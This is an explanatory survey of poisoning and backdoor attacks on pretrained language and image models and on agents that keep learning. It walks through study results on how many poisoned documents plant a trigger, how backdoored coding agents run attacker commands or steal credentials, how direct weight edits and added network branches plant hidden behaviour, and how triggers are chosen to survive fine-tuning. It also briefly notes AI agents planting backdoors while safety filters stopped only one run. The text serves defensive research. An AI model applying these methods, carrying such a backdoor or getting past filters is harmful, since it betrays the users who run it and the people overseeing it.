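# Security Attacks on Pretrained Models and on Models That Keep Learning

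## Reused models, models that keep learning, and what an attacker can change

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, so most organisations start with a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on broad data, and train it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. This further training is called fine-tuning. An adopter is anyone who takes a model from someone else to use or fine-tune. Some adopters continue to update the model after release, based on what its users do. Each of these practices lets outsiders influence how the model behaves, and security researchers study how an attacker could exploit that influence.

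Pretrained models can be adapted many times in succession. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One IBM language model there had 146 descendants over five generations, each made by altering an earlier model. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), about 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from an original. Reuse is also concentrated. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Alibaba's Qwen family was the base of 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. They counted only derivatives that had more than five downloads and whose uploaders tagged the parent model, so private fine-tunes are excluded. Qwen is not a single target, since the Qwen3 series alone contains 66 models, but a flaw in one popular base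 model could still spread to many derivatives.

### One model from pretraining to its latest update

Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026, passed through nearly every stage that matters here. It began as Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Developers commonly scrape that text from many public sources, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss, and training steps the other way:

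new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

In practice, the computer averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and the formula is the same no matter who wrote them. An attacker's text can therefore change the weights just as any other text can, so attacks on training data don't need to exploit any other weakness.

Cursor got Kimi K2.5 through a third company, Fireworks AI, whose platform hosts models for training and use, according to a Moonshot statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company first continued pretraining the model on data that was mostly code. It then did a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests paired with good answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the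 result into a reward, and an update makes high-reward behaviour more likely. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights that they can test, release or go back to.

Cursor updated all the weights. Adopters with less computing power often train an adapter instead, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two small matrices to a large weight matrix. One LoRA run in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in image models, updated 2.54% of the parameters. People share adapters as separate files, so an adopter may combine a base model from one stranger with an adapter from another.

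Cursor continued to train its Composer models after releasing them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, runs a set of evaluations and, if it finds no significant regression, deploys the new checkpoint. The reported gains are from the earlier Composer 1.5, where the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Repeatedly updating a model as data arrives is called online learning. Continual learning is the related problem of learning a sequence of tasks without losing earlier abilities. Developers often address it with replay, which mixes old examples into new training.

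The table shows who held what in March 2026. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired the company.

| Step | Data | Weights and code | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Moonshot selects it; strangers on the web typically write it | Moonshot | None beyond the text itself |
| Access to the base model | None | Moonshot supplies the weights; Fireworks AI hosts them | None |
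| Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Cursor | Cursor, starting from Moonshot's weights | None beyond the example answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Cursor chooses the tasks | Cursor | Cursor's scoring rules |
| Deployment | Users write requests and supply files | Cursor | Users react to the output |
| Later updates | Users' sessions | Cursor | Users' reactions, which Cursor's rules convert into rewards |

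No row puts everything in one party's hands except the middle ones, and even there Cursor built on weights that it had not trained.

### Attacks that change the model and attacks that leave it alone

Poisoning means changing what a model learns by inserting or altering training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose, and that condition is the trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack by NIST's account, the trigger was a small patch on an image. Poisoning is thus a method and a backdoor is a result, and neither implies the other. Poisoned data may simply make a model worse. An attacker can also build a backdoor without touching any training data, by editing the weights directly or by adding a hidden branch to the network's structure, as Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, set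 out. (NIST files direct edits to the weights under "model poisoning". The narrower sense, training data only, is the one in use here.)

Two better-known attacks do not change the model's weights. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that an untampered model produces a wrong output. Prompt injection places hostile instructions in text that a language model processes, such as a web page it has opened, so that the model follows them instead of its owner's. The effect of either attack ends when the input is removed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes prompt-only attacks from its survey because they change no parameters. The distinction between prompt injection and poisoning is less firm for a model that learns from its own traffic. If an injected instruction is logged and the log is used in the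 next round of training, the instruction also poisons the training data.

Attackers who change a model have different goals, and some want to damage its performance in general. NIST describes an early case in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. Such damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy measurements. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls it sabotage when the target is an advanced AI model, and adds that some sabotage could hurt real-world performance without lowering benchmark scores.

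Other attackers want the model to make errors on chosen inputs. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) defines this targeted attack as one that makes the model misclassify a particular example. The example could be a piece of malware that its author wants a scanner to pass. The attacker does not need to change that file after training, and average accuracy barely changes because almost every other input gets its usual answer.

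Triggered behaviour is more flexible, because the attacker can apply the trigger to inputs that did not exist at training time. According to NIST, backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. This is true of a patch on an image but too strict as a general rule, because some triggers occur without the attacker's help. In a scenario of Banerjee's, a coding model writes exploitable bugs whenever its input contains the naming styles and comment conventions of American software projects, which the attackers never have to plant. Banerjee doubts that this backdoor would stay hidden, since such a common trigger would probably fire during testing before release. An obscure phrase would be much harder to find by accident, but only code containing the phrase would be at risk.

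### Four questions about the attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. It mainly covers what the attacker can change, what they know, when they act, and whether they see how the model responds. Comparing success rates from two experiments is of little use unless their threat models match.

Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker access: the fine-tuning data, the weights themselves, an adapter that others will download, and a commercial fine-tuning service where the attacker can only upload data and observe the output. Childress and colleagues add the network's structure and the software that builds it. With a model like Composer, an attacker can also use user feedback. Some kinds of access are far easier to get than others. Banerjee points out that anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison pretraining data, but cannot control whether the page survives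 filtering or whether later training wears away the effect. The data for later stages mostly come from private sources, so poisoning them has usually required an insider. Learning from users weakens that barrier because anyone with an ordinary account can contribute to late-stage training, though they cannot decide how much weight their contribution gets.

An attacker may know everything about a model (a white-box attack), little or nothing beyond its answers (black-box), or something in between (gray-box). *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) divides this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the victim uses, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, and NIST defends them mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Open models make these assumptions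 more realistic, because anyone can study the published weights of a popular base model and so know the starting weights of thousands of fine-tuned models, even without knowing their final weights.

When an attacker acts and how much of the model they can see tend to go together, and these distinguish two kinds of attacker. The first kind acts once, before release. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, the attacker publishes a tampered image model but cannot control how adopters fine-tune it, so they have to guess the victim's task. They gather a small set of data resembling what the victim will probably use, simulate fine-tuning on it, and adjust the backdoor so that it still works after the simulated fine-tuning. If the guess is badly wrong, the attacker cannot try again.

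The other kind of attacker keeps interfering after the model is first trained. *Gradient Shaping* allows for an attacker who waits and adds poison when the victim updates a trained model. In *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019), the attacker sees each new training example and the current state of the model, and may alter the example before the model learns from it. Each alteration carries a penalty, so the attacker tries to steer the model towards a chosen state with the smallest total penalty. This is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) explains that the problem is hard in principle because the attacker must predict future data and future states of the model, including the effects of their own interference. It may be easier in practice, since the same study found that a simple greedy strategy can do nearly as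 well as the best one.

The 2019 paper calls this adaptivity potentially more severe than one-off poisoning. The argument is convincing for a small model whose state the attacker can see, but it applies only partly to a commercial service. A Composer user sees the model's answers but not its weights, and contributes a tiny share of the billions of tokens in each cycle. The company also tests every checkpoint and can restore an old one. But tests for regressions on ordinary tasks do not check for a trigger that nobody has thought to try, and a new checkpoint every few hours gives a patient attacker many chances to see what worked.

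### Counting an attack's successes

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, they add the trigger to every test image and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Jin and colleagues also report a stricter flip rate. It looks only at images that do not belong to the target class, and counts those that the model assigns to some other class without the trigger and to the target class with it:

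flip rate = images that switch to the target class when the trigger is added ÷ all images that truly belong to other classes

The attack success rate and the flip rate can differ greatly. Suppose a test has 1,000 tissue images, 500 with a tumour and 500 without, and the attacker's target class is "no tumour". If the model is perfect and the trigger does nothing, the model still correctly assigns the 500 healthy images to "no tumour", so the attack success rate is 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50%. The flip rate is 0 ÷ 500, or 0, because no image switched class. The model's ordinary errors can raise the attack success rate further. If it misses 100 tumours and raises 50 false alarms, it labels 450 + 100 = 550 images "no tumour", which gives an attack success rate of 55% and a flip rate that is still 0.

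Jin and colleagues tested an older attack, Latent Backdoor, on tumour images from a hospital that the model had not seen in training. Its success rate was 57.02% but its flip rate was only 1.89%, so an inert trigger would have produced nearly all of the apparent success. Their own attack scored 91.94% and 71.81%, so its trigger plainly had an effect even by the stricter measure, the flip rate. An inert trigger's success rate falls as the number of classes grows, to about 10% with ten balanced classes and 2.2% with 45. On a 45-class set of aerial scenes, Latent Backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was 2.26%, which is chance level.

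The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model still shows the attacker's behaviour. For a classifier, it makes sense to count only images from outside the target class, since the target label is correct for the rest. A high rate is bad for the attacker because the behaviour then turns up in ordinary testing. The rate also needs a baseline, since the flawed tumour model above, which mislabels 100 of its 500 tumours as healthy, would have a false trigger rate of 20% even without a backdoor.

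Those 100 tumours already carry the target label and cannot switch to it, so even a flawless backdoor in that model could reach a flip rate of only 80%. A high flip rate also does not prove that anybody tampered with the model, because a well-optimised pattern may flip a clean model's answers too, as adversarial examples do. To check for tampering, a tester has to run the same pattern on an untampered copy and compare the flip rates.

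## How a backdoor is planted in a pretrained model

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data, editing its weights after training, or changing the structure of the network. Data poisoning is the oldest and most studied method. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced it in *BadNets* (2017). In one experiment, they took a classifier for American road signs and added training images of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained network still recognised ordinary stop signs, but it classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

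### Why a network learns the trigger so easily

The attack works because stop signs with that sticker hardly ever occur in ordinary data. Consider a simplified classifier that gives the attacker's label the score

score = w · x + v × t

Here x is the ordinary content of the image, w is the weights on that content, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and v is the weight on the trigger. The gradient of the loss with respect to v is proportional to t, so it is zero for clean images, and they never change v. Poisoned images keep increasing v until the trigger outweighs everything else in the image. Accuracy on clean images hardly drops, because v × t is 0 when the trigger is absent. The poisoned images also shift w slightly in the wrong direction, but they are few, and the clean images correct the shift.

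The same model suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share. Suppose N of the M training examples carry the trigger, and the computer averages the gradient over batches of B examples. Poisoned examples then make up a share N/M of an average batch, and one pass through the data takes M/B batches. If each poisoned example pushes v with strength g, the total movement of v is

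step size × g × (N/M) × (M/B) = step size × g × N/B

The size of the dataset, M, cancels out. Adding clean data lowers the share of poisoned examples in each batch but proportionally increases the number of batches. In a real network the cancellation is only approximate, because the internal features that respond to a trigger also respond a little to ordinary inputs, so clean examples gradually weaken the association.

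*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a slightly richer case, a single quadratic neuron. Poisoning a fraction π of the neuron's training data changes its accuracy on clean data only by an amount on the order of π. As π shrinks, the required trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2) if training only reweights fixed features, but only as π^(−1/4) if the neuron learns new features, as deep networks do. The poisoned share therefore still matters in this theory, but only weakly. With 20 times more clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, the trigger would need to be about 4.5 times stronger with fixed features and 2.1 times stronger with learned ones.

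### Getting poison into a pretraining corpus

The BadNets attacker ran the training, which an outsider who writes for the public web cannot do. But Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders could already poison web-scale datasets in practice. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two weaknesses that the earlier study exploited. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an address on the list and change what it serves. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

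Graf and colleagues looked at a less obvious opening, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped poisoned text for the real comments in their own copies, without posting anything. Of these comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that a randomly chosen page carries poison into the corpus is therefore

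0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted them. Online advertisements did not work because the crawler does not extract their text.

### The 250-document study

The target of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained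 the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this twentyfold difference in share had no visible effect on the outcome.

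The study also tested two other behaviours. In the first, the model switches from English to German after the trigger. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the association. In the second, a fine-tuned chat model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate of this attack.

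This is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, at least for simple behaviours. It's weaker evidence that 250 documents are enough in general, because the researchers varied model size during pretraining only for the gibberish attack. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They listed that as an open question, along with whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

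### Harder behaviours need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text. They then used clean data to train the models into agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. The attacker's goal was to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. With 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining text, the agent never did so at any model size.

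Comparing the studies by number of documents overstates this failure. The documents in this study averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the study by Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of them are a fairer match for the original 250. With 2,500 documents and a trigger made of rare characters, the backdoor was still very weak, and the 4-billion-weight agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of the test prompts. These were also single runs, and the results were erratic. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-weight model but less than 1% in both the smaller and the larger one.

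The study's main result required far more poison, 0.1% of the corpus or about 500,000 documents. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and the figure for a single try was 50.9%. With the rare characters as the trigger, the two figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. However, the prompts with company paths were requests to set something up, where downloading a program is a natural step, while the rare characters appeared in unrelated tasks. The tests without a trigger also used ordinary shell tasks rather than the same setup requests with the path removed, so some of the gap may come from the kind of request.

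The form of the documents mattered as much as their number. Documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% figure, while sample conversations showing the behaviour produced 3.2%. A filter that searches web text for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the more effective documents.

The complexity of the trigger also affects how many samples an attack needs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested increasingly complicated rules for recognising the trigger, starting from a single word. With the most complicated rule, most runs had not reached the target error even with 10,000 samples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used a much simpler trigger, the length of the input, and 90 poisoned samples gave an average attack success rate of 91%. This example also shows that a trigger doesn't have to look odd, though it must be rare enough for the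 attacker's purposes.

Researchers can do many fine-tuning runs, which makes fine-tuning a cleaner test of whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight agent 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more usually did. The share of poisoned examples did not predict success, but the size of the clean set varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues.

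Clean examples instead kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who trains the model can discard failed runs, but one who only supplies data usually cannot.

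A fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a given behaviour with a given trigger and training procedure, largely regardless of how much clean data there is. But the number differs between behaviours by orders of magnitude, and 250 is near the bottom of the range for pretraining. It is also unclear how the number depends on model size. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with size. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of the effect after instruction training. The two studies planted different behaviours and covered different ranges of model size, and neither tested models close to the size of the largest commercial ones.

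### Corrupting the actions that an agent learns from

Attackers can also poison an agent's fine-tuning data less directly, through web pages or software tools. Developers often let a capable "teacher" agent work with websites and tools, record what it sees and does, and fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who cannot edit the recordings directly but controls a page or tool that the teacher uses. The attacker hides an instruction there to send private information to an outside server, and the teacher obeys. The recording then pairs the hidden text with the leak, so the student learns to leak private information when it sees that text.

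The researchers tested this on two standard sets of tasks, one in customer service and one in web browsing. Poisoned recordings made up 5% of the customer service data and 2.3% of the browsing data. The poisoned browsing recordings had passed two rounds of checking by other language models, one to label each recording with a goal and one to judge its quality. When the same hidden text later appeared, the student models leaked data in 100% of the customer service tasks and 91.65% of the browsing tasks.

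Prompt injection explains only part of the effect. The text that triggers the student is itself an instruction, and the models leaked data in 17% and 41% of tasks when Boisvert and colleagues gave them the same text before fine-tuning. The rest of the effect came from training, so the injected instruction had also worked as poison. The instruction remains in the recordings, where a filter can detect it. One safety filter caught 69.3% of the poisoned browsing recordings without a false alarm, but it missed hundreds, more than the 225 that had been enough to give some effect in a separate test.

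That separate test gave the attacker direct access to the data. In customer service, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. In web browsing, with 5% of the data poisoned and triggers of equal length, natural-looking text worked 98.2% of the time and a random string of identifiers only 8.4%. This difference contradicts the simplified classifier above, in which any rare pattern would work equally well. A real network has to build a feature that recognises the trigger, and it can probably do so faster from features it already has.

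### Poisoned coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands on the user's own machine. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in the post *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper that shares three authors with the post, tested the attack that uses a poisoned checkpoint. The attacker in the paper fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as an improved coding model, and has no further control over who uses it or how.

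The agent encounters the trigger in something it reads while working, such as a file. It then issues a harmful tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out automatically. Earlier attacks on agents mostly relied on the text conventions of one program. Many programs now accept tool calls in similar standard formats, so the same backdoor can work in several of them, or the attacker can restrict it to one. Syros and colleagues tested two open models in three coding programs, with attacks that stole data, altered the system or destroyed work. The highest success rate was 96.2%.

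Planting the backdoor was harder than in a chat model. Fine-tuning on poisoned recordings made the models worse at coding, which might have discouraged people from adopting them, and a round of reinforcement learning was needed to recover most or all of the lost performance. The finished models sometimes scored better than the clean originals. The poisoned examples also contained written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger, and the attack almost stopped working without it. A user who reads the agent's reasoning therefore has some chance of noticing the attack, but the final answer is less likely to reveal it. In *SilentCall*, the agents never mentioned the theft in their replies when decoding was deterministic, whereas the original model, shown the same action in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

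### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has a copy of a model does not have to train it. Researchers developed model editing for a harmless purpose, which is to correct a fact in a language model without retraining it. Methods such as ROME alter a feed-forward layer, a part of the network that multiplies an incoming list of numbers, k, by a matrix of weights, W. The editor looks for a change Δ to the matrix that meets two conditions:

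(W + Δ)k = v, for the one pattern k whose effect should change

Δk′ ≈ 0, for the patterns k′ that ordinary inputs produce

Here v is the output that leads the rest of the network to the new answer. When the edit corrects a fact, k is the pattern that the subject of the fact produces. In a backdoor, k is the pattern that the trigger produces, and v leads to the attacker's response. Both conditions can hold together if k points in a direction that ordinary inputs rarely use. Poisoned training exploits the same rarity, but it needs thousands of updates to reach a change that the attacker here calculates directly. BadEdit does this for language models, using a small set of poisoned examples.

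In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to plant backdoors in five open models that process images and text. The agents did all the work and altered the models without any training. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and the backdoor was meant to make them pass an unsafe image as safe if it carried a practically invisible trigger. This worked in 93% to 100% of cases. The success rate counts only images that the altered model would have flagged without the trigger, so it is closer to the flip rate than to the usual, more generous measure. On the other two models, which read text in documents, the attack succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

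Scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents changed at most 0.023% of the weights in any model, and each completed run cost about $10 to $29. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run and let the others finish.

The researchers also asked an AI agent to audit the models. The agent could read a model's weights but could not run the model or compare it with the original. It flagged every altered model and none of the clean ones. This is encouraging, but the study produced only seven altered models, all by the same general procedure, which leaves concentrated and fairly conspicuous changes. A backdoor that training has spread thinly over billions of weights might look quite different.

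In *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Priyadarshini (2026) reported another low-cost attack in July, in which a cybersecurity researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100.

### Adding a branch to the network

A network's computation graph specifies which operations it performs and in what order. Poisoning and model editing change only the weights that those operations use, whereas an architectural backdoor adds operations of its own. In the simplest form the altered network computes

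output = f(x, weights) + h(x)

Here f is the normal network and h is an extra branch of fixed operations that returns zero unless the input contains the trigger. Since h has no weights, training cannot change it. Training on clean data also doesn't push the rest of the network to compensate for h, because h is zero on all of that data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed in 2022 that such a backdoor can survive retraining from scratch, which would erase anything stored in the original weights.

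The attack fails if an adopter loads the published weights into their own trusted copy of a standard architecture, because that copy doesn't contain the branch. The attacker needs the adopter to run the attacker's definition of the network. That can happen when an unusual model comes with its own code, or when a file stores the graph together with the weights. The branch only does arithmetic while the model is making a prediction and need not touch the rest of the computer, so it is not malicious code in the usual sense.

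A fixed branch is also fairly crude. The attacker has to design a trigger detector by hand, and retraining may change how the later layers process the branch's signal. Causing a wrong answer is therefore probably easier than causing a particular one, unless the branch acts on the final output and the attacker knows how the adopter has ordered the labels.

### Access, cost and traces compared

| | Training data | Weights | Architecture |
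|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | For pretraining, a way to publish text on the web; for fine-tuning, control of a dataset or of a site or tool used to collect it | A copy of the model, and adopters who take the altered version | Adopters who run the attacker's definition of the network |
| Effort or cost | From 250 documents for gibberish to about 500,000 for the strongest result of Hu and colleagues; roughly 100 to 1,000 examples to fine-tune an agent | About $10 to $29 per model in *TrojanMaxxing* | A few added operations and no training |
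| Can the attacker test the result first? | Only if they also train the model | Yes | Yes, though retraining by the adopter may change the effect |
| Traces left behind | Poisoned documents or recordings in the training set | Differences from the original weights, sometimes in a few conspicuous places | Extra operations in the graph, with weights that may look normal |

Editing a model requires the fewest resources of these attacks and is the most predictable, but it reaches only those who download the altered copy. Poisoned web text can reach every developer who uses the same crawl, though the attacker has little control over whether it works. An adopter can inspect a downloaded model's graph and compare its weights with an official release, if one exists, but usually cannot see the pretraining data. Getting a model directly from its original developer protects against a third party's edits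 and added branches, but not against poison that the developer collected from the web.

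## Whether a backdoor survives later training

Most adopters fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data, which the attacker has not touched. This might remove a backdoor, because the new data doesn't contain the trigger. Nothing would then maintain the link between the trigger and the attacker's behaviour, and the new training could gradually overwrite it. A network that learns one task and then another often gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a backdoor is in effect a small extra task that the adopter never practises.

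Clean training often weakens a backdoor, sometimes greatly, but not for the reason given in the argument. An attacker who understands the actual reason can build a backdoor that survives clean training.

### An unused link does not fade by itself

The trigger's absence from the adopter's data mostly helps the attacker, because training on triggered inputs with correct answers would directly correct the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, chose rare words as triggers partly because fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word.

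Nor does the link need maintenance. In the simplified classifier used earlier, clean data never change v, the weight on the trigger, however long the adopter trains. Some training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay, but the effect is small. With a decay of 0.01 and a step size of 0.00005, 3,000 steps shrink an unused weight by

3,000 × 0.00005 × 0.01 = 0.0015, or 0.15%

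Real backdoors fade because a real network uses the same weights to process triggered and clean inputs, with no separate weight v. An update that improves answers to clean inputs therefore also changes the response to triggered ones, which can weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

### The effect of one clean update

Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants on triggered inputs. Let g_b be its gradient and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data, both at the current weights θ. A clean step of size η moves the weights to θ − ηg_c. For a small step, the change in a smooth function is approximately its gradient times the movement, so

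L_b(θ − ηg_c) − L_b(θ) ≈ g_b · (−ηg_c) = −η (g_b · g_c)

The inner product g_b · g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01, then

with a cosine of 0.6, the change is −0.01 × 0.6 = −0.006

with a cosine of −0.2, the change is −0.01 × (−0.2) = +0.002

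In the first case the adopter's clean training strengthens the backdoor, and in the second it weakens it.

This first-order rule omits a term proportional to η², which depends on how sharply the backdoor loss curves. That term matters for a well-planted backdoor because the model is near a minimum of the backdoor loss. There g_b is close to zero, so the first-order effect is tiny, while the loss curves upward in many directions. A long run of clean steps can therefore weaken the backdoor even if the two gradients are slightly aligned at the start.

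Kurita and colleagues made early use of the rule in an attack on the language model BERT. During poisoning, they added a penalty whenever g_b · g_c was negative, so that later clean training would interfere less with the backdoor. They also replaced the trigger words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, with ones typical of the target class. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embeddings of words that rarely appear in its training data, so these replacements were likely to survive.

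The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as an adopter would, and measured the attack success rate only on inputs outside the target class. In one test, the adopter was classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and the attacker had only a different set of reviews. The success rate after fine-tuning was 14.5% with ordinary poisoning and 99.8% with the penalty. With two other substitute datasets, however, ordinary poisoning also reached 100%. On spam detection, the full method reached only about 58% even when the attacker had the adopter's own data, perhaps because spam contains strong signals of its own.

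Raising the step size of the sentiment fine-tuning from 0.00002 to 0.00005 weakened the backdoor, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 65%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

### Choosing a trigger that clean training supports

An attacker can also plant the backdoor in an ordinary way but look for a better trigger. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for trigger tokens whose gradient pointed in a similar direction to the clean task's gradient. They tested this attack, called P-Trojan, on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer a sentiment question when the trigger was present. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data from the same task, as an adopter might do to remove a suspected backdoor.

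In the smallest model, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor with a gradient similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70%. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. This supports the idea that gradient alignment helps a backdoor survive, but on a simple reading of the first-order rule, the ordinary backdoor should have become stronger too, since its similarity was also positive.

One reason it did not is that the rule is local. It describes a single small step, and the gradients change as training moves the weights. The theoretical bound that Cui and colleagues derived also includes a cost for distance. In simplified notation,

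new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2)Δ² − kΔ × cosine

where Δ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and β and k are positive constants. The bound rules out an increase only while Δ is below 2k × cosine/β. A cosine of 0.60 therefore allows three times the distance that 0.20 does, and neither gives a guarantee for long training.

The other reason is that the researchers measured similarity on the embeddings in the model's final layer, while the rule concerns gradients over all the weights. Backpropagation converts a gradient on the embeddings into a gradient over the weights in a way that depends on the input, so two gradients can agree on the embeddings but conflict in the weights. The proof behind the bound treats this conversion as the same for triggered and clean prompts, but in real networks it may differ.

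A control experiment makes it less likely that just any optimised trigger would have worked as well as P-Trojan's. Cui and colleagues also optimised triggers to produce the attacker's response easily, without regard to alignment. After clean fine-tuning, those backdoors succeeded 91%, 4% and 77% of the time in the three models, while P-Trojan succeeded 100% of the time in all three. The ordinary backdoor almost disappeared from the two larger models, though in one of them it had worked only 46% of the time before fine-tuning.

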